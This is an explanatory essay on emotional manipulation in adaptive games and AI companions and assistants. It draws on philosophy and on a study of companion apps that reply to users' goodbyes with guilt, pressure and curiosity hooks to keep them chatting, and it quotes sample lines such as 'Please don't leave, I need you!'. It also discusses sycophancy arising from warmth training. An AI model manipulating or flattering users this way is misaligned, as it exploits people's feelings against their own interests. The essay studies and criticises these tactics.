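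*Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* (Karhulahti, 2024) describes a similar problem in research on "addictive" design. Near misses on slot machines are a famous example of a feature that supposedly keeps people gambling. A review Karhulahti cites found that they were associated with larger bets in one study and smaller bets in another, and had no effect in a third. If researchers can't establish the effect of something that simple, they should be wary of condemning a feature of a complicated video game without studying how people experience it.

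Deterding and colleagues also object that the 2013 paper names no ethical theory. Its talk of intent, consent and contracts suggests an ethics of duties or agreements, but readers can't tell which, and they may overlook questions about consequences or care. Most theories would condemn a designer who tricks people against their interests and without their consent, but the choice of theory matters a good deal for the exercise game, which an ethics based on agreement would condemn and one based on outcomes might allow.

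Their last objection is that the list of patterns reflects taste. Free social games such as *FarmVille* were on the rise at the time, and Deterding and colleagues accuse the paper of presenting a preference for older console and PC games as ethics. That is a little unfair, since the list also includes features of *Call of Duty 4*, *Battlefield 3* and *Street Fighter X Tekken*, the last of which charged players $20 to unlock twelve characters already on the disc they had bought.

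But the treatment of gambling supports the objection. Zagal and colleagues exempt it because the gambler has presumably made an informed decision, even with the odds heavily against her. A *FarmVille* player who has lost a few crops also knows how the game works, so it is hard to find a principle that exempts roulette but not withering crops. Loot boxes are hard to classify because they look exempt as a form of gambling but fail one of the paper's own test questions, which is whether the player knows what she is getting for her money.

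Zagal and colleagues suggested asking, for instance, how likely players are to regret their spending or lose track of it, and whether a game takes far more time than they expected. Deterding and colleagues would keep those questions, along with an interest in transparency and regret. Regret is particularly useful because researchers can ask people about it, but it can mislead. People regret things they chose freely, and someone who never notices a trick may never regret it.

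### Intent, interests and consent

Current definitions often leave out intent. Zhang and colleagues count any design as a dark pattern if it impairs people's ability to make autonomous and informed decisions, whatever the designer intended. This let them look for dark patterns just by playing the opening stages of 18 free mobile games from China and Japan. They still used the categories from 2013, along with a later one for psychological tricks. Leaving out intent makes dark patterns much easier to find, but it also removes the distinction between bad design and bad faith that Zagal and colleagues started from.

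The requirement that players have a negative experience is weaker still. Zagal and colleagues raised the problem themselves, asking whether a player who doesn't know about a game's hidden purpose can have a negative experience of it. Someone can enjoy every minute of a game while spending more on it than he can afford. What he lost is a better guide to whether the game harmed him than how he felt while playing.

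That leaves three conditions to test on AI that talks to people about their own lives. The first is intent, or whether anyone meant the system to influence the user's emotions in this way. It is also unclear whether it matters if the behaviour emerged from training unplanned. The second is whether the adaptation serves the user's interests or only the company's. The third is consent, which requires the user to understand enough for their agreement to count. The magic circle helps with consent in games, because a person who starts a horror game has some idea of what is coming, but someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce hasn't agreed to enter a game.

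## What makes an emotional influence manipulative?

The best-known definition of a dark pattern has been criticized for resting on no stated ethical theory. Philosophers do have theories of manipulation, though they haven't agreed on one. Most start by distinguishing rational persuasion, which gives people good reasons, from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. Guilt trips, nagging and flattery seem to be neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys attempts to define this other kind of influence. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, has defended two of the theories himself.

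Three cases make the theories easier to judge. A horror game uses a player's pulse to time its monster's appearances and raise his dread. A matchmaking system finds an easy opponent for a player who might quit. An AI companion, whose user has just typed that she is going to bed, replies that it will be lonely and begs her not to go.

### When an emotion fits

All three systems stir people's feelings, but that alone doesn't make them manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener feels sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. This is moral persuasion, and the listener probably wouldn't understand the famine any better by feeling nothing.

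According to Noggle, emotions help people think by picking out what matters from everything they could attend to, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Fear, for example, makes people notice a tornado coming their way. On this view, emotions can also direct attention badly, and Noggle describes two ways this can happen.

An emotion may not fit the facts. Jealousy fits if a lover has been unfaithful, but Othello's doesn't, because Iago has led him to believe in an affair that never happened. An emotion can also be the wrong kind for the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad about it, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her instead.

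An emotion can also be based on true beliefs but give them too much weight. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Tonight is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. He tells her nothing false, and she already knew what he wanted, but he uses her sympathy to get her to give his wishes more weight than they should have on her night.

A warning and a guilt trip can both work through feeling, but they differ in whether the feeling helps the person understand her situation. Fear of a real danger informs a decision. Guilt fits when someone has done wrong, and a user who closes an app at bedtime has wronged nobody if the program doesn't mind. Even if the program had feelings of some sort, going to bed would be an odd thing to feel guilty about. Its plea would then be like Hansel's sulk, giving its wishes more weight than a tired person owes them.

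### Trickery, and whose standards count

Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. On his account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. This "trickery" account is attractive because it brings lying, temptation and playing on feelings under one idea. It also explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and not in another. For example, conditioning is therapy when a psychologist uses it to give a patient desires that match the patient's own judgement.

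The definition needs someone's view of what is ideal, and Noggle chose the influencer's. He compared manipulation to lying, because a person who asserts what she believes to be false is lying even if her claim turns out to be true. An uncomfortable result is that a sincere racist who whips up fear of his neighbours is not manipulating anyone, since he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says that the man is guilty of something else, possibly worse. Similarly, a developer who believed that his AI companion missed its users would not be manipulating them by having it say so.

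Other philosophers hold that the mental state must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. That seems right for products, since users who are made to feel groundless guilt have little interest in whether the developer was sincere.

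Nagging is the harder problem for the trickery account. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides nothing, and the parent can give in without forming a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Yet most people would call the nagging manipulative.

### Influence that people don't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The best argument for this view is that people who know about an influence can allow for it. A customer who doesn't realise that a salesman is flattering her can't discount the flattery, and will treat the resulting decision as entirely her own. People who later discover such an influence often say they feel like puppets. The view also suits software, which can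 learn people's weak spots and act on them without their noticing.

Manipulation often happens in the open. Klenk collects examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a worker competing for a promotion drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. He does not hide his aim.

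Defenders of the hidden view can reply that he coerced the colleague if she could not resist, and persuaded her with bad reasons if she could. That is hard to accept, because he exploited her weakest point for his own benefit, and her knowing this does not make his behaviour any less manipulative.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether a salesman manipulates a buyer depends on how alert she is, because his trick stops being manipulation once she sees through it. He worries that policymakers would then try to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Requiring only an attempt to hide the influence would avoid this problem, but it would still exclude Janice's father, who hid nothing.

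On a variation of this view, manipulators hide their purpose, even when their influence is visible. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not the teenager, whose purpose is obvious.

### Going around reason, or using it

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Joseph Raz writes that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This explains how manipulation differs from rational persuasion, and it would correctly count subliminal advertising as manipulative if such advertising worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, read literally, this definition excludes guilt trips, because the person being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. Broadening it to cover any influence that isn't an argument would make dressing up for a job interview manipulative. And if "reason" is widened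 to include emotion, we still have to decide which emotional appeals are acceptable.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 version avoids much of this. He argues that manipulators exploit a person's reason rather than bypass it. They interfere with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has, while relying on her to deliberate. Janice's father needs her to think about her parents' fear and conclude that she should stay at home. The remaining difficulty is deciding which reasons count. A user has a reason to sleep, but she may also feel she has a reason to be kind to her companion, and someone has to decide whether she does.

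### Pressure short of coercion

The cases of the teenager and Janice's father are much less of a problem if manipulation is a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this approach in a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine. They imagined a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it. The doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced him.

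Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who see pressure as manipulative therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation, and many would add trickery as another. But this doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues in a 2025 book that trickery and pressure both cause mistakes. Trickery gives someone a faulty mental state, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement. For example, a user may know that she should go to sleep but stay because saying goodbye feels so unpleasant. Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival book the same year, has questioned this account. Giving in to pressure may not always be a mistake, since a parent who buys a phone to end a month of nagging may have made a sensible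 bargain.

Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition. On his view, people call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a machine. Several features make the description more apt, such as getting into the person's head, exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. None of these is essential, and there is no sharp boundary. This account fits ordinary usage well, but it offers little help with borderline cases, which are the ones people argue about. The disagreement continues. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, introduced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. The first issue is scheduled for September 2026, and replies by four other philosophers are scheduled for March 2027.

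### Not caring about reasons

Klenk moves the attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to care about. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a chosen method.
- He disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people a reason to meditate, but they are if the designers wanted people to use the app more and would have sent them whether or not they showed such a reason. It doesn't matter whether meditating is good for the user, because the test is why the designers chose the method. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this lack of concern for showing people reasons "indifference",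 because his earlier word, "carelessness", suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan meticulously.

Klenk's account covers both hidden and open manipulation, and it doesn't require anyone to want the target to make a mistake, so it fits a company that adjusts a product to raise a metric. But it is also very broad. Klenk admits that it covers many ordinary sales, as well as parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. He accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and leaves the question of when manipulation is wrong to a separate theory. In ordinary speech, though, the word is usually a criticism, and people who complain of being manipulated are objecting to more than the fact that nobody tried to show them a reason.

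### The three cases compared

The table applies each account to the horror game, the matchmaker and the companion. Its entries depend on the assumptions that players expect fair matches and that the companion's makers use the plea to keep people talking.

| Manipulation as | Horror game raises dread | Matchmaker arranges a win | Companion pleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if he knows the game is trying to scare him | Yes | No, unless a hidden purpose counts |
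| Bypassing reason (literal) | Nearly, for sudden shocks | No | No |
| Interfering with reasons (Renzo) | No | Probably | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the company wants her to misread the win | Yes, if the makers think the guilt is groundless |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Probably, in his neutral sense | Yes | Yes |

The horror game is the least manipulative of the three systems, although it comes as close as any of them to literally bypassing reason, since a sudden crash may make a player jump before he has had time to think. The monster doesn't exist, but dread of it fits the story, and the designers aren't trying to make him believe in the monster or carry the fear into any decision outside the game. Klenk's account is the most likely to count the game as manipulative, because a designer who picks whatever sound raises the pulse most doesn't have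 to care whether it gives the player a reason to be afraid.

Timing a weapon discount to coincide with his panic is different, because his fear of an imaginary monster then affects how he spends real money. The timing is hidden from him, his fear should have no bearing on the purchase, and the designers would time the discount this way whether or not he had a reason to buy.

The matchmaker is harder to judge because its player enjoys a real win and nobody has pressured her. It is trickery because she is likely to take the win as a sign that she is improving or that her luck has turned, when the company chose her opponent so that she wouldn't leave. However, engineers who are trying to reduce churn may never have thought about what she will believe. If so, they did not intend to mislead her, and on Noggle's 1996 account they did not manipulate her. On Klenk's account they did, because they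 would have given her the easy opponent whether or not she had any reason to keep playing.

The companion reverses the results for hiddenness and pressure. The user knows exactly what it is asking for, so on the simplest version of the hidden view, its plea isn't manipulative. Yet the plea is the clearest case of pressure among the three, because it makes leaving unpleasant. A defender of the hidden view could say that the plea looks like affection but is meant to keep her using the app. But then whether it is manipulative would depend on how cynical she is, and cynicism may not protect her. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer who doesn't plan to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. Although she knows exactly how the targeting works, she starts to doubt her decision.

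This difference affects what a company should do. If the problem is concealment, the company can tell players how it chooses their opponents, so they can decide what a win is worth. Disclosure would help much less with the companion, because a user can know why it pleads and still feel guilty, so its makers would have to remove the plea. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that leads people to call something manipulative, and this comparison supports her. It doesn't settle what to say about pleas that nobody wrote, which a model might pick up in training. Accounts that require an intention to mislead do not easily cover those pleas, but Klenk's could still apply to a developer who chose the training without caring how it would make the companion influence people.

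### Manipulation that isn't wrong

Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Suppose an interrogator plays on a terrorist's emotions to find out where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would say that he should let the bomb explode rather than manipulate her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two explanations of why he may do it. One is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but saving lives outweighs the wrong. On this view, he should still prefer an honest method if he has one. The other is that manipulation is usually wrong but in some settings isn't wrong at all. Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two. Drama that plays on the emotions is an example of manipulation that isn't wrong, as is misdirection in games. Even if Klenk is right to call the horror game manipulation, it belongs with these examples, because its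 designers have no reason to wish they had frightened the player some other way.

If a user were in danger and a companion used guilt to keep her talking until help arrived, the companion would be closer to the interrogator. The plea might well be justified, but it would be better to keep her talking by honest means.

Harm is one reason manipulation can be wrong, but it can't be the only one, because many people object to tricking someone even for her own good, as with the game that fools its players into exercising. Another common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Sarah Buss disputes this. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, because courtship often involves a good deal of it. This argument doesn't justify every tactic the maker of a romantic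 companion might use. Buss claims only that manipulation is often benign, and a user who would welcome flirtation may not welcome being made to feel guilty whenever she tries to leave.

Claudia Mills offers another reason. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", judging them by what they make people do rather than by whether they are good reasons. That describes the matchmaker almost literally, since the company gives the player a win only to keep her playing. Still, one easy win does little damage, and how serious her complaint is probably depends on whether she loses anything she values, such as sleep or fair competition.

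Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is ever wrong in itself. She thinks that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, so anyone who criticizes an AI companion for pleading with users would have to say which right the pleading infringes. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts as manipulation the small ways people put each other at ease, such as calming someone's insecurities without giving her an argument. An assistant that softens its tone for an anxious user might be doing much the same.

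For companions, the most useful suggestion may be Patricia Greenspan's, that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and that these terms differ between relationships. Noggle had similarly argued that strangers have no general agreement not to manipulate each other, but that genuine friendship depends on giving manipulation up. A shopper expects an advertisement to work on her feelings and can be on her guard. A company that offers a companion as a friend asks its user to drop that guard, so it has less excuse than an advertiser for using her guilt to stop her from leaving.

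## How do assistants and companions read and answer a user's feelings?

A conversation can go through the same four stages of an affective loop as a game. But a companion could plead with its user at bedtime without such a loop, because its maker could send the same words to everyone who types "good night", whatever their mood.

The stages look different, though, starting with elicitation. StartleMart had to create its own triggers, such as shattering glass, but people mostly bring their feelings to a chatbot from elsewhere, after a row with a sister or while waiting for a biopsy result. The chatbot's replies then stir further feelings, for example through praise or a joke that falls flat. A player can usually leave his fear of a monster behind when he quits, but a user worried about a biopsy will still be worried after she closes the app.

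A text chatbot detects a user's feelings mainly from what they type. Users choose their words, so they can hide or fake a feeling, much as people could with eMoto's stylus. Voice reveals more because tone is harder to control than words, so a user who says "I'm fine" may still sound upset.

### Guessing a mood from words

Language models can guess a writer's mood from text, but their guesses often differ from the writer's own account. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' guesses with emotions that people had disclosed themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model scored above 40% at matching either the emotion word itself or the basic emotions and sentiment behind it. Most models got the basic emotions or the sentiment wrong in most of their guesses. GPT-4o, the best of the chatbot-style models, did about as well as far smaller models built to fill in missing words.

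The test is harsh, because a guess that correctly named sadness could still fail for missing a trace of fear. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. And a chatbot rarely needs the exact word, since it only has to tell upset from cheerful to know when to soften a reply. Still, the study judged guesses against what the person said she felt, which is a good standard.

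Emotions are especially hard to read in short messages because a phrase like "Great, thanks" could express gratitude or anger, depending on what came before. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes prompts that include earlier dialogue to help a model interpret such ambiguous emotions.

Memory extends the same idea across conversations. The software keeps notes or old chats and gives the model the relevant ones along with the new message. If a user mentioned last month that her mother was in hospital, "back there again tomorrow" becomes much easier to interpret. But even if earlier lines of one dialogue help a system, that doesn't show how accurate it is with memories that are weeks old, and old notes can mislead. A model with a note about a divorce might answer a plain question about house prices with unwanted sympathy. Axios' *The risks of giving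 ChatGPT more personality* (2025) raises a different worry, that tailoring both tone and memory to one person can create false intimacy.

### What happens to the sound of a voice

In many voice systems, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The language model in this "cascaded" design never receives the sound, so it gets the same words whether the user was laughing or close to tears. *SpeechSense* (2026) describes the design as dominant in industry, although transcription "irreversibly strips away" how the person spoke.

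The alternative is a model that processes the sound directly and could, in principle, respond to a tremor or a flat voice. *ParaS2S* (2025) tests whether a system does so. A speaker says "I just bumped into my ex" in a surprised voice and then in a sad one. The words are neutral, so a system has to use the tone to reply sensibly to both.

Many earlier tests were less careful. If someone says "I'm devastated" in a devastated voice, a model can identify the emotion from the words alone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that several existing benchmarks included emotion or sarcasm, but none directly checked for this shortcut. *MERaLiON-SER* (2025) goes further and describes general-purpose audio models as consistently favouring words over tone. That paper presents a specialised emotion recogniser, so there was an incentive to stress the weakness of general models.

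*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) independently supports their view. The researchers erased information from inside two models. Erasing the information about words reduced performance almost to zero, while erasing the information about sound had a much smaller effect. Erasing sound lowered the performance of a model called Ultravox by 3.1% on MELD, a collection of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and by 15.7% on a test that used computer-generated speech. The researchers suspected that quirks of the artificial voice had inflated the second figure. The models evidently retain more information about a speaker's tone than they use.

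Cascades also work better in noise. When background noise was as loud as the speech, the cascades in the same study lost 0.5–4.2% of their performance, compared with 3.9–12.7% for the direct models. So a company that takes phone calls from busy streets has a reason to keep transcribing, even if it loses the caller's tone.

Direct models are improving. The *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a new audio model, reports that the model recognised emotions 10 to 25 percentage points better than earlier methods on a standard benchmark. A few months later, *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding* (2026) compared strong systems of both designs under the same rules and found that emotion remained difficult for all of them. Both results can be true, because a model that improves greatly from a low starting point can still make many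 mistakes.

Some of the standard recordings are also easier to interpret than real-life speech. Two well-known collections, RAVDESS and CREMA-D, consist of actors performing basic emotions, and a caller who is trying not to cry may sound nothing like an actor playing sadness.

### Where the change of tone comes from

A reply can change in wording, length, pace or the sound of the voice. The most visible source of these changes is the system prompt, written instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI invites other companies to set a voice agent's tone, pace and style this way.

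A prompt can direct the voice as well as the words. LiveKit's *Making voice agents sound human with expressive mode* describes a tool that adds instructions to the prompt telling a language model to tag its reply for warmth, hesitation, a laugh or a sigh. A speech synthesiser then speaks the reply as tagged. The language model in a cascaded system can therefore choose a gentle delivery when a user reports bad news, even though it receives only a transcript of what the user said.

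Users can sometimes adjust an assistant's tone themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI let people set ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm to "more", "less" or "default" (Çıtak, 2025, *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*). Few adaptive games offer players a similar setting. But ChatGPT's settings control the general tone of its replies and don't specify how it should respond when a user is upset.

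Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update was meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. By OpenAI's own measure, responses that fell short became 65–80% less common. In this case, people decided how the model should respond to a particular state of mind, much as a game designer would.

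Companies can also fine-tune a model for warmth in general, which may make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently. Even if the company can do this, a given warm model could still be sycophantic.

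Much of the tone probably comes from a less deliberate process during training. People compare or rate possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. If raters prefer a gentle answer to an unhappy message, the model becomes gentler with unhappy people, even if nobody writes a rule about unhappiness.

### Adapting without a detector

If a user typed, "My dog died this morning. Can you help me move a dentist's appointment?", most chatbots would say they were sorry before dealing with the appointment. They don't need the separate emotion detector, or the rule for using its readings, that an adaptive game usually would. A chatbot is first trained to predict text, and in human writing, condolences tend to follow news of a death. Training on ratings of its replies then strengthens the pattern.

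Something like detection still takes place inside the model. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) examined how language models represent emotion in their internal states, using texts that ranged from tweets to German drama. Altering those states could change which emotion the model attributed to a text. But this information is held in the same network that writes the reply, so there is no separate reading for a designer to look up.

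This makes mistakes harder to trace. When *Nevermind* misread its players, its makers could change how the game combined its signals. A chatbot's developer can retrain the model or rewrite the prompt, but there may be no single rule linking sadness to reassurance. It is also harder to tell what feeling the system is meant to produce. The racetrack generator's target level of arousal was a line on a graph. A high rating for a chatbot's reply could mean that it comforted the rater, flattered them, or just answered the question.

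Companies often specify how an assistant should respond to feelings in broad terms. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that people want an assistant to adapt its tone to the conversation, with "more empathy when talking about health or relationships" and more directness when they are searching for something. This aim covers whole subjects, so training has to determine what more empathy means for a person who is angry about her diagnosis or relieved by her divorce.

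### ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI has used all the main designs for speech. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound in a single model but had to wait for the user to stop speaking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming speech while producing its own. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or say something like "mhmm". When it was released, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice or dictation.

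As of early December 2026, users can still choose the older designs, Standard and Advanced. Both retire on December 11, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* says anyone still using them will move to Live. Standard deletes the audio after transcribing it, unless the user has agreed to share it for training, while Live stores audio clips with the chat for 30 days. Live can use memory, but it doesn't support video, so it can't see the user's face during a call.

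ChatGPT's preset personalities do not currently apply to Live, though users can ask for a different tone during a call. The voice model passes harder questions to a text model, which may get the user's words without the way she said them. That would bring back some of the weakness of a cascade.

OpenAI's launch documents report which system people preferred after conversations of five to ten minutes and how natural each one felt, but not how accurately GPT-Live recognises a mood. In the emotional reliance results in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the main new model scored 0.82 for responding safely to difficult prompts taken from real use, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*, OpenAI insists that GPT-Live is an assistant and not a companion, though some people will presumably use it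 as a companion anyway.

### A voice system sold for its empathy

Hume AI, which specialises in emotional expression, sells a system much closer to the classic affective loop. Its Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of a user's speech and attaches the results to each sentence of the transcript. Few chatbot makers link moods to replies as explicitly as Hume AI does in *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, which describes answering frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy.

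A model uses the measurements and the words to generate a reply and guide how the voice will sound. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* cautions that readings for single words depend heavily on context and are more stable for whole sentences. Even a stable reading can mislead, since a tired customer may sound sad and someone used to hiding anger may sound calm.

EVI measures emotional expressions explicitly, but the effects of its training are harder to trace. Hume AI said on its website in 2025 that EVI recognises 51 emotional expressions and uses reinforcement learning to optimise for "user satisfaction". The current version, EVI 4-mini, also requires a language model from a partner such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so another company's training can affect what the user hears.

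Businesses that build on EVI also receive the expression measurements and can decide how to use them. Hume AI suggests training an AI tutor on the expressions that predict students' performance and well-being. It also suggests adding laughs, frustrated sighs and signs of boredom to the engagement and retention figures that companies track when they test product changes. A developer could use the sighs to find and fix an annoying feature, or just as easily to learn which tone keeps people talking longest.

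Interest in the technology goes beyond Hume's customers. In January 2026, Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several engineers left for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as part of a licensing agreement. Hume continues under new leadership, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI*.

### Ani's affection score

Ani is an animated companion in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can talk to her by voice or text. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes her flirting with the user while music plays in the background. Unlike a plain text chatbot, Ani has a body, clothes and a soundtrack, so xAI can stir feelings in many of the ways a game designer can.

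Ani's personality comes at least partly from a written prompt. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that xAI's website had exposed the prompts for several Grok characters, including hers. A reposted copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes her as a 22-year-old from a tiny town who grew up with a small dog called Dominus. She likes people with "nerdy" passions and dislikes arrogance and small talk that goes nowhere. These tastes matter because the user is trying to win her affection.

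The app tracks this with a score. CyberLink, a software company unconnected with xAI, says in its *Complete Guide to Ani* that the score ranges from −10 to +15 across five levels. Ani becomes more affectionate as the user interacts with her, and the fifth level unlocks exclusive responses and animations. Some behaviour presumably lowers the score, since it can fall below zero.

An affection score represents how a fictional character supposedly feels about the user. It doesn't measure the user's own feelings, though it is easy to mistake for emotion detection. The score could rise in the same way whether the user is lonely, amused or merely curious about the next animation. It is a game mechanic, and its main emotional effect probably comes from giving the user something to earn.

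xAI may have changed these features since the start of 2026. In a risk assessment that January, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, described relationship levels and "streaks" that unlocked special clothing. Streaks reward regular use, much as *FarmVille*'s crops punished absence. The app also sent notifications inviting people to continue sexual scenarios. None of this requires the system to know the user's mood, though a language model that writes Ani's lines can still adapt to it.

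### Games and conversations side by side

The table compares adaptive games with the three products. The entries for emotion are partly inferred, because makers of conversational AI describe how a system should sound more often than what its user should feel.

| | Adaptive games | ChatGPT's Live voice | Hume's EVI | Ani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system senses** | Pulse, sweat, facial expressions or records of play | Words and the sound of the voice, with memories of earlier chats | Words, with separate measurements of tune, rhythm and timbre | What the user types or says, with a running score for the relationship |
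| **What it varies** | Difficulty, level layout, sights, sounds and characters | Wording, tone, pace and when to speak | Wording, tone of voice and when to speak | Wording, shows of affection, animations and clothing |
| **What emotion it aims at** | Usually one the designer can name, such as fear, calm or absorption | Rarely a named one; ease in conversation, and support for people in distress | Satisfaction, and presumably relief when someone is frustrated or sad | Attraction, attachment and the pleasure of earning a reward |
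| **Who set the target** | The designers, or a publisher that wants to keep its players | OpenAI, partly through people's ratings of replies; users can ask for another tone | Hume, through its training, and the business that builds the product | xAI, which wrote the character and chose what to reward |

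## Do companion apps use emotion to stop people leaving?

Many popular companion apps use emotion to stop people leaving, at least some of the time. The best evidence comes from a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, which Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes. They studied how companions reply when someone says goodbye. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that they chose this moment because the user so clearly wants to leave. A question that keeps someone talking mid-chat may just be good conversation, but that explanation is less plausible after she has said she is logging off.

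### Two hundred goodbyes per app

The team tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's next message was emotionally manipulative, and they nearly always agreed. PolyBuzz sent such a message in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, never did.

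The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Over all 1,200 goodbyes, the share is about 31%. (In their closing discussion, the researchers write "nearly half", which fits neither figure.)

The researchers sorted the manipulative messages into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the companion implied that it would be hurt if the user left, and in 20% it pressed the user with questions. Some messages offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen yet (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%), or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (3%). The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some messages combined tactics.

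Nobody was really leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". In the team's preliminary study of three apps, only about a quarter of real users said goodbye, and the rest presumably just closed the app. However, the apps' attempts to stop people leaving began after only four exchanges, so they don't require a long relationship.

Some of these replies may also be role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team picked popular characters at random, and someone who chooses to chat with a jealous vampire may want him to grab her arm when she gets up to go. (Whether choosing him amounts to consent is a separate question.) But role-play can't easily explain the whole pattern. Character.ai's rate of emotional replies to goodbyes was less than half of PolyBuzz's, although the team chose characters in the same way. On Replika, the team set up new profiles instead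 of picking popular characters, and replies still used emotion to discourage leaving in 31% of conversations.

### What the tactics do to people

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion it built with GPT-4. The software then told them their required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

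| Jessie's reply | Example | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Holds the user back | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
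| Dangles something | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell did, and the curiosity hook in the last row worked best by far. News reports often repeat the paper's claim that engagement rose "up to 14x", which refers to the number of messages. The hook increased the time people stayed by about 80 seconds.

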